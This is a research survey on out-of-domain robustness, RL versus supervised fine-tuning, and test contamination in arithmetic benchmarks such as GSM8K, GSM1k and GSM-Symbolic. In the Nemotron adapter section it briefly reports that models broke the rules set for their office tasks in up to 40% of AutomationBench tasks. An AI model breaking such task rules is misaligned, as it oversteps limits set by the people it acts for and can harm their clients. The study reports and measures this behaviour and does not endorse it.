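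Pretraining also reduced the loss in accuracy from training on a different set of film reviews. On IMDb, models trained on SST-2 scored lower than those trained on IMDb by 11.9 points for the LSTM with word2vec, 4.3 for BERT Base and 1.5 for RoBERTa. The contrast between models was largest on sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. On video captions, the LSTM scored 85.9 after training on video captions and 38.3 after training on image captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.9 and 94.3.

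Other changes of source made little difference to any model. Even a classifier that only counted words never lost more than 7.6 points between cuisines. BERT Base, trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Some large drops remained even with pretraining. In the similarity task, RoBERTa's score fell from 91.3 on headlines to 75.5 on the other news sentences.

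### Model size and pretraining data

Larger models did not have smaller drops in accuracy. Averaged over the four similarity pairings, BERT Base lost 8.0 points and BERT Large lost 11.0. BERT Large still had higher out-of-domain accuracy on film reviews, so "no more robust" here refers only to the size of the drop.

RoBERTa, which is about the size of BERT Large, lost 5.8 points on the same four pairings. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to larger and more diverse pretraining data. This is plausible, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens, 280 times as many as BERT.

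Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect text unlike its training data, so that a developer could send such text to a person. They trained classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and flagged any text on which a classifier had low confidence. They set the threshold to catch 95% of texts from five unrelated datasets, then measured how many film reviews were flagged by mistake. Random guessing would flag 95% of them. On average, the LSTM with word2vec flagged 92%, RoBERTa 43% and BERT Large 31%. RoBERTa was therefore worse than BERT Large at detecting text from new sources, although it was the most accurate model on such text.

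### BOSS: choosing harder tests

By 2023, some researchers thought tests of this kind had become too easy. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier researchers had chosen datasets mainly by popularity. One of their examples was *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 13 public datasets used as out-of-domain tests for eight standard language tasks. Researchers also often paired SST with IMDb, although both consist of film reviews.

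Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one in-domain dataset and three out-of-domain ones. The in-domain dataset had to be large and varied. For the out-of-domain datasets, they took at most one from each kind of source, preferred those that differed in meaning from the training data, and then favoured those on which a model trained on that data did worst.

For sentiment, they chose Amazon reviews as the in-domain dataset because these cover 29 product categories. They measured similarity by having another model convert each text into a list of numbers, averaging the lists within each dataset and comparing the averages. A score of 100 means that two averages point in the same direction. They also trained T5, a pretrained model from Google, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all the candidates:

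| Candidate | Source | Similarity to Amazon | T5 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

T5 scored higher on IMDb than on Amazon, its own domain, where it scored 90.9%. This may be partly because IMDb and DSC have only positive and negative reviews, while the other datasets also have neutral ones. Yuan and colleagues selected DynaSent, SemEval and SST.

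The table also shows that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to accuracy. DynaSent is closer in meaning to Amazon than Yelp is, yet T5 scored 42 points lower on it, probably because people wrote many of its sentences to fool a sentiment model. Choosing datasets by how badly a model does on them makes a benchmark harder but less representative, so a drop on BOSS does not indicate how much accuracy a model would lose with a typical change of source. This method is also more likely to select datasets with different annotation rules, which can lower a model's score.

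### Robustness methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues then tested five methods intended to improve robustness, three of which can be used on all five tasks. FreeLB makes small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent each word during training, focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples, and label smoothing discourages extreme confidence. Of these three, only FreeLB scored higher than plain fine-tuning when averaged over the 15 out-of-domain datasets, with 55.2 against 54.3. Label smoothing scored 54.0 and focal loss 53.8.

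FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning on nine of the 15 datasets, by up to 6.1 points. But it lost 2.4 points on one set of news stories, and its average gain of 0.9 points is small next to in-domain scores that were mostly around 90. The other two methods, random edits to the training sentences and a model ensemble, apply only to the classification tasks, where both had lower averages than plain fine-tuning.

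A bigger pretrained model helped more than any of these methods. On four of the five tasks, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5 matched the smaller fine-tuned model's average in-domain score of 90.5 and scored 3.7 points higher on the 12 out-of-domain datasets. On the fifth task, finding names of people, places and organisations, it did badly even in-domain. The gain on the other four qualifies the 2020 finding that size did not reduce the out-of-domain drop, though that finding concerned other models and milder changes of source.

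### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

BOSS also compared small fine-tuned models with large general ones, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers gave these models instructions, with or without a few solved examples, and left their weights unchanged. The table compares text-davinci-003, given in-domain examples, with the small fine-tuned models. The last two columns are averages over three datasets.

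| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Prompted, in-domain | Fine-tuned, out-of-domain | Prompted, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Sentence inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models were better on every in-domain dataset, and the prompted model was better on nine of the 15 out-of-domain datasets. Yuan and colleagues recommended fine-tuning when enough in-domain data are available and prompting a large model for unfamiliar text. Some large models were unsuitable, such as LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. With examples in its input, it scored 39.8% on MNLI, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

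The way BOSS was built biases this comparison against small fine-tuned models. Yuan and colleagues chose the out-of-domain datasets partly because those models did badly on them, but did not select for the prompted models' weaknesses. A fairer comparison would have used datasets chosen without testing either kind of model. The prompted models may also have seen the datasets in pretraining, in which case the datasets are not out-of-domain for them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the only shift they can be sure of is time. A reliable test of these models would need data released after their pretraining data was collected.

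### What "out-of-domain" means for a model trained on the web

The LSTM of 2020 had learned sentiment from IMDb reviews, so anything else counted as out-of-domain. When a model has been pretrained on much of the web, "out-of-domain" can mean at least three things.

"Out-of-domain" can be defined relative to the fine-tuning data, whatever the pretraining text contained. BOSS uses the term this way for its small models, and this definition is still useful for measuring what fine-tuning does. It doesn't apply to a prompted model that wasn't fine-tuned on the task.

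"Out-of-distribution" can also be defined relative to the pretraining text. This is closer to what people usually mean by "unseen", but outsiders can rarely check it. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) openly assumes that its two test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it covers. A test can also stop being out-of-distribution in this sense. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports this concern for images, citing the argument by a newer test's creators that ImageNet-C, an older set of corrupted photographs, is often no longer out-of-distribution for models trained at web scale.

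Even a full list of the pretraining text would not establish which text is out of domain for a model. The model may have seen a few thousand words in a rare dialect and learned little from them, or it may handle a new kind of document easily because it resembles several familiar ones. The remaining option is to define the boundary by what the model represents well, which requires examining its internal activity.

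### Looking for the boundary inside a model

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, **x**. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to rebuild **x** from a few active "features", out of thousands available:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

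ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength zᵢ. Training adjusts W, b and D to keep x̂ close to **x** while penalising the total strength of the features. Researchers often find that single features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Suresh and colleagues reasoned that an autoencoder trained on familiar text would have trouble with unfamiliar text. It would need more features, or features that are rarely active, or it would rebuild **x** badly. They combined these signs into one "energy score":

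F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

s is the median rebuilding error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often feature *i* was active in that data. With natural logarithms, a feature that was active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that was active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

To test the idea, the researchers needed to know what text was unfamiliar to the model, so they trained a small one, with 25 million parameters, only on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors. They then added errors to new stories. The number of active features rose steadily with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had an error. With half the words misspelt, the average energy score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same stories without errors.

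The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With errors in 5% of each question's words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the errors again activated extra features. Two OpenAI models, whose internal activity the researchers could not inspect, also lost accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. Raising the share of misspelt words from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points. If misspelling alone caused the losses, one would expect the first few errors to have a smaller effect.

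When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on stories with errors, stories with high energy scores led to a final loss over 3% lower than the same amount of text with low scores. This suggests that the score captures something about what the model has yet to learn.

The energy score is weaker evidence of a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. Its correlation with two established measures of unfamiliarity was less than 0.09, so the three would place different texts outside the model's domain. The autoencoder also has its own training data. Llama's was trained on a million chatbot conversations, and it may mark a text as unusual because such conversations rarely contain anything similar, even if Llama handles the text well.

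Suresh and colleagues also used the method to improve Llama's accuracy on Spoken-SQuAD, whose passages are speech-recognition transcripts containing misheard words. They trained the model so that its features on each transcript moved towards those typical of the clean text. Exact-match accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean passages. Most of the gain was therefore a general improvement at the task, and the out-of-domain drop narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points.

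### Imitation and reward

Developers now usually train a pretrained model further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well training with each method carries over to altered tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images.

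One task is a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. In training, the instructions say that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the altered version, they count as 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a 2, a 3 and a 4, for example, 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 works under the training rule, but the altered rule requires a different solution, such as 13 + 2 × 4 + 3.

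The other task is to follow walking directions through a city. The model is trained to choose compass directions such as "northeast", then has to choose turns such as "slightly right" in the altered version. In both tasks the prompt states the current rule, so the model has all the information it needs. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, by replacing black cards with red ones and New York with other cities.

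They gave the model some SFT first, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The scores on the altered tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task | What changed | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Value of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | Value of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
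| Navigation, text | Names of directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Names of directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, images | Colour of cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered the score in every row, and RL raised it. On text navigation, only 1.3% of steps were correct. Choosing at random among the allowed actions would do better, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

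This is another case of underspecification. Under the training rule, a model that has learned "a king is 10" and one that has learned "look up the value of a king in the instructions" give the same answers, so they get the same in-domain score. RL used the same single rule but more often produced a model that could follow a new one.

### How far the contrast holds

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the card game without SFT first, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance on the altered rule when the starting model had been given too much SFT. The results support using a moderate amount of SFT before RL rather than replacing SFT with RL. Chu and colleagues note that the need for SFT depends on the starting model, since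 DeepSeek had succeeded without it.

The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answers during RL after a checking program reported what was wrong. On the text card game, RL with up to ten checks improved the altered-rule score by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points with only one check. Some of the gain credited to RL in the paper's title may therefore come from practice at correcting errors. Even after RL, the model solved only 15% of the hands under the new rule.

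*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data of models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap between the two methods. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers reasoned better than models trained with RL. If the choice of examples can close much of that gap, then the 2025 result partly reflects the examples that Chu and colleagues used for imitation, all of which followed one rule.

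### Training on one kind of expert task

Both altered tasks closely resemble the training task. A model that gets better at the card game under a new rule won't necessarily get better at anything else. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on larger changes. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training data and four of the twelve main benchmarks, so the company has an interest in the outcome.

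Nemotron 3.5 Super is an open model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters. Mehta and Chen trained five separate adapters (small sets of extra weights) for it, using RL without adding an SFT stage. They trained each adapter on one dataset: coding, requests with many constraints, office work with software tools, charts, or questions about PDF documents. The adapters gained between 4.5 and 13.8 percentage points on benchmarks in their own domains.

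The results were much more mixed when the test differed from the training in some larger respect:

| Adapter | Test | Difference from training | Change, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | MultiChallenge | Conversations instead of single requests | +8.3 (5.5 to 11.2) |
| Documents | AutomationBench | Office software instead of PDFs | +8.0 (5.2 to 11.0) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Different agent software | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
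| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Different benchmark | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
| Charts | Chartography | No tools | +0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| Charts | ChartQAPro | Different benchmark, no tools | +0.1 (−0.7 to 0.9) |
| Charts | OCR-Reasoning | Reasoning about text in images, no tools | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.1) |

Some of the gains depended on the tools available in training, most clearly for the chart adapter. It gained 11.2 points on Chartography with those tools, which let it run code and enlarge parts of a chart, but almost nothing without them. It had apparently learned to measure bars and points with code instead of judging them by eye, and it did not get noticeably better at reading charts directly. The document adapter also gained less without its tools, 3.4 to 5.0 points on a PDF benchmark instead of 13.8.

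The document adapter's gain on AutomationBench is the only large one in a domain that Mehta and Chen describe as entirely new to the adapter. The benchmark's office tasks require the model to use e-mail, spreadsheets and other software. The adapter had never used such software in training, but it raised the pass rate by 8 points, from 13.5% to 21.5%. The adapter trained on office work raised it by 12.7 points.

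Mehta and Chen attribute the transfer to a tendency to look things up. In one task, the model had to convert invoices to dollars at the latest available rates. The original model failed to find the spreadsheet with the rates and used rates from memory, while the document adapter kept searching and found it. Across all tasks that came with a spreadsheet, the original model never opened the spreadsheets or the file store in 27.5% of cases, compared with 11.7% for the document adapter. This explanation is reasonable because the document training rewarded answers with exact values from the source, but Mehta and Chen did not test it by removing that part of the reward.

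The study doesn't include an adapter trained by imitation, so it can't show whether RL caused the transfer. Mehta and Chen cite two 2025 studies of RL in which the amount of transfer depended on the domains, so transfer between one pair of domains is weak evidence of transfer between others.

The document adapter raised the pass rate but did not make the model safer to use. AutomationBench tasks come with rules, such as not sending a statement to a client whose balance is below a set minimum. The share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0% with the document adapter. It fell from 37.3% to 32.5% with the office-work adapter, whose training had penalised forbidden changes.

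## School arithmetic: fresh problems, altered numbers and leaked answers

Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that their prompted models had seen the BOSS test questions in pretraining. The same doubt applies to most public tests, and several research groups have examined it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all solvable with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). Testers usually put a few solved problems in the model's input and let it write out its reasoning. A program then compares the model's final number with the reference answer.

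The test problems and their worked solutions are on the public web, so pretraining data collected from the web may include them. Developers commonly delete documents that share long runs of words with a test, but Talwar cites work arguing that such filters often fail. He adds that problems may also leak indirectly, as when a company trains on questions that testers sent to its models, or when smaller models learn from text that a contaminated larger model wrote.

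### Three causes of a drop on fresh questions

To check whether a model has memorised some of a test's answers, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether it does worse on them. A lower score may be due to memorisation, but the new questions may also be harder, or the difference may be due to chance.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 public questions right but 840 of 1,000 fresh ones, a drop of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is plus or minus 2.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

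To find out whether the fresh questions are harder, the tester needs solvers that cannot have memorised the old ones, such as people who have seen neither set or models trained before the old set was public. If several older models of similar ability lose 2 points on average, harder questions account for about 2 points of the 6-point drop.

To test for memorisation, the tester can check which of the old questions the model can recite. Suppose it can recite 400 of the 1,000 word for word, and that it got 384 of these right (96%) but only 516 of the other 600 (86%). If the older models do equally well on both groups, the 400 are not easier, and memorisation is the best explanation for the difference. Scoring 86% on the recited questions too would have lowered the model's score on the old set from 90% to 86%, which accounts for the other 4 points.

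Real cases are harder to interpret because each of these estimates has its own sampling error, and a model may benefit from having seen a question even if it cannot recite it.

### GSM1k: a new test of equal difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied this check to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. The idea came from the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, but the image classifiers in that study, unlike language models, had not been trained on much of the web.

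Zhang and colleagues put most of their work into making the new set, GSM1k, as hard as GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took as many. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which can make them harder for language models, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 to make the answers similar in size.

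They then compared the difficulty of the two sets in several ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, although a difference this small could be chance.
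- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which learned from text older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence, because models that old solve few such problems.

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every version and size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, had little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

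The patterns by model family are stronger evidence than most single results, because a 2-point drop in one model could easily be chance on test sets of this size.

A model that scores lower on new problems can still solve many of them. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. Its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but memorised answers cannot explain most of that score.

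Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models had no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without memorised answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This favours the second explanation. If it is right, a model without a drop may still have been trained on the test questions.

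Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret but committed to publishing it by June 2025, so it may be in the training data of models built since then.

### Does a high probability indicate memorisation?

To look for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set. For a text of *c* characters and tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

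(1/c) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

They divided by characters because models split text into tokens differently. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). (The paper's abstract labels this figure r², but the main text reports it as the correlation.) The correlation is modest, and some of it could come from familiarity with the style of such problems.

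The exceptions also suggest that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. Mixtral-8x22b assigned GSM8K the lowest probability of all the models and its Instruct version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned GSM8K a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model passed on information about the correct solutions during training. The Llemma models assigned GSM8K a high probability but showed hardly any drop. Their developers had published the training data and reported very few GSM8K problems in it.

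Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by training on similar problems or keeping the version of the model with the best GSM8K score. Miller and colleagues looked for this adaptive overfitting on SQuAD and did not find it.

### GSM-Symbolic: changing names and numbers

Another way to get fresh questions is to alter old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as divisibility where a whole number is needed. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

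They also made harder versions. In one template, a call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a second price cut after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. A further dataset, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that is meant to have no effect on the answer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

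| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps or conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem does not change its answer, so it tests stability, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, but they also conclude, much more broadly, that current models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

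The results with extra clauses only weakly support this conclusion. These clauses make the problems harder, so even a solver who reasons properly but makes occasional mistakes would do worse on them. The fall in scores also varied widely between models, and o1-preview scored higher with two extra clauses than without them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, but chance alone would produce a range of about this size. For a model with 82% accuracy, the standard error on 100 independent questions is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 17 points apart. The variation does mean that the model solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but occasional slips would produce the same pattern.

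### How large is the drop from new numbers?

The evidence for a drop depends on how one treats the score on the original 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Phi-3.5-mini's new scores average 82.1 with a standard error of 0.5, so its original score of 88 is about 12 standard errors above that average.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objects that the original score is also an estimate, so a test should compare two samples. On 100 problems, a score of 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop is 5.9 points plus or minus 6.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, which they don't accept.

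A comparison of two independent samples ignores the fact that every new problem is a version of an old one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took this into account. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted a separate equation for each:

logit P(correct) = a + b · v + uₜ

Here *v* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and uₜ accounts for the difficulty of each template *t*. If *b* is negative, the model does worse on new versions. To measure the uncertainty in *b*, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of templates.

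Eight of the 20 models had a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5% threshold, so the drop is probably real for some models. Phi-3.5-mini was among the eight, although its drop was not significant in the two-sample calculation. The other 12 models may also have dropped, because a test with only 100 templates could easily miss a real drop of 2 or 3 points.

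In the 2024 experiment, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they averaged on the new versions. This also adds little evidence, because all the models faced the same 100 problems. If the original numbers happened to be easy, most models would do worse on the new versions.

Some evidence suggests that this happened. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers. They measured a problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its integers. A problem with 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4. Controlling for load explained half of the cases that were still significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and found that two of the models they tested could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But a model that does one sum reliably may still make mistakes when it has to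 keep track of several in a word problem.

Długosz and colleagues also tried four alternative prompt formats, in which they reworded the solved examples or had the models write a short program instead. Five of the eight models no longer had a significant change under any of the four. A drop that can disappear when the prompt format changes is a poor basis for a general claim about whether language models can reason.

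### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drop on GSM-NoOp is too large for any of these objections to explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Solved examples did not fix such errors in the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues examined most closely, even when all eight examples were versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

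The supposedly irrelevant clause may matter to the answer. A reader could reasonably think that a problem mentions small kiwis because they should not count. In another problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and the two OpenAI models subtracted the donations. o1-preview's answer is harder to defend in a problem that gives current prices and adds that they were 10% lower last year, because it calculated the customer's bill from last year's prices.

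*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 test of this explanation. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic researchers worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 of 945 problems.

The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop was about as large as in 2024 on the unfiltered problems, but on the filtered ones it was between 0 and 2 points and could not be distinguished from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one available when GSM-Symbolic appeared, so its smaller drop on the filtered problems must come from the change of questions.

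This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but with 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of a few points. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, so the two judges often disagreed about what is irrelevant. The filter may also have removed the most distracting clauses, which a test of distraction needs most.

Changing the names and numbers in problems barely lowered the best models' accuracy even in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions. The LessWrong post treats the benchmark as saturated. These results indicate that strong models do elementary arithmetic reliably, but they do not show whether GSM8K was in the models' training data.

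### Letting a base model write on

A more direct way to find leaked questions appeared in November 2026. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models ordinary test prompts, each with some solved examples and a question. Testers normally stop the model after its answer. Qin and colleagues let it write on, up to a fixed length, and compared what followed with the rest of the test set. (They also tested coding agents, which come up in the next section.)

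After one question and answer, a base model will often write another in the same format. If it wasn't trained on the test, it should make up the new question. After answering the first GSM8K test problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's second and third problems in order, with worked solutions, though neither problem was in its input.

Qin and colleagues counted such a case only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with differences allowed only in capitals and spacing. They didn't count paraphrases, the question in the prompt or the solved examples. For GSM8K, the model had to reproduce the full question and the final number but not the reasoning.

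By this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. ERNIE also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. This is much stronger evidence of leakage than a high probability or a drop on fresh questions, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce hundreds of questions exactly by luck.

WinoGrande, another of the 20 tests, is an exception to the rule. It consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one can easily write the other. All four models matched 12% to 15% of it, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as evidence of leakage. They also warn that a result of zero does not prove that the training data were clean. The model may have seen a question without reciting it in this test, or may have learned it in a reworded form.

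### Marking leaked answers wrong

Qin and colleagues then recomputed each score, counting every recited question as wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. The last two columns below are averages over all 20 tests.

| Base model | GSM8K recited, % | GSM8K, reported | GSM8K, Anti-Hack | Average, reported | Average, Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8 | 84.15 | 83.62 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
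| Hy3-preview | 5.1 | 85.29 | 80.97 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4 | 71.72 | 68.84 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1 | 91.21 | 17.21 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last by average score. About a third of DeepSeek's small loss comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of leakage.

The Anti-Hack score is a conservative correction because it gives no credit for a recited question, even if the model could have solved it. The score would equal the model's true ability only if the model would have failed every question it can recite, which is very unlikely for ERNIE on GSM8K. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its 17.21 points come from correct answers to the other 19.9%. Its accuracy on those questions is therefore about 86%, close to DeepSeek's 84%.

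The 86% figure is not a reliable estimate of ERNIE's true score either. It rests on about 260 questions, which gives an interval of plus or minus 4 points. If 80% of the test set was in the training data, the rest probably was too, and the model may have benefited from questions it did not recite. The recited questions may also differ in difficulty from the others. The Anti-Hack score does show how little of the reported score comes from questions without detected leakage.

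### Estimating the clean score

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, try to estimate what a model would have scored without the leak. They propose that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data and record how many times they add each one. The developers can then measure how the model behaves on questions it has certainly seen, and use this to calculate the probability that it has memorised each of the other questions.

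For question *i*, let mᵢ be this probability and let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. A second predictor, usually another language model, supplies cᵢ, the probability that the model would have been right without the leak. The combined estimate of the clean score for *n* questions is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ mᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · yᵢ ]

If the model has probably not memorised a question, its own answer counts. If it probably has, the prediction replaces the answer.

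The invented model with 400 recited questions shows when this matters. In one case, it would have got 86% of the 400 right without the leak, the same as for the other 600. In another case, the 400 are harder and it would have got only 70% of them right. The scores in per cent, assuming that both predictors are perfect, are:

| Method | Leaked questions typical | Leaked questions harder |
|---|---|---|
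| No correction | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Mark leaked questions wrong | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Drop leaked questions | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Combined estimate | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| True clean score | 86.0 | 79.6 |

Dropping the leaked questions corrects the score only if they are as hard as the rest. If they are harder, the remaining test is easier and the score is still too high.

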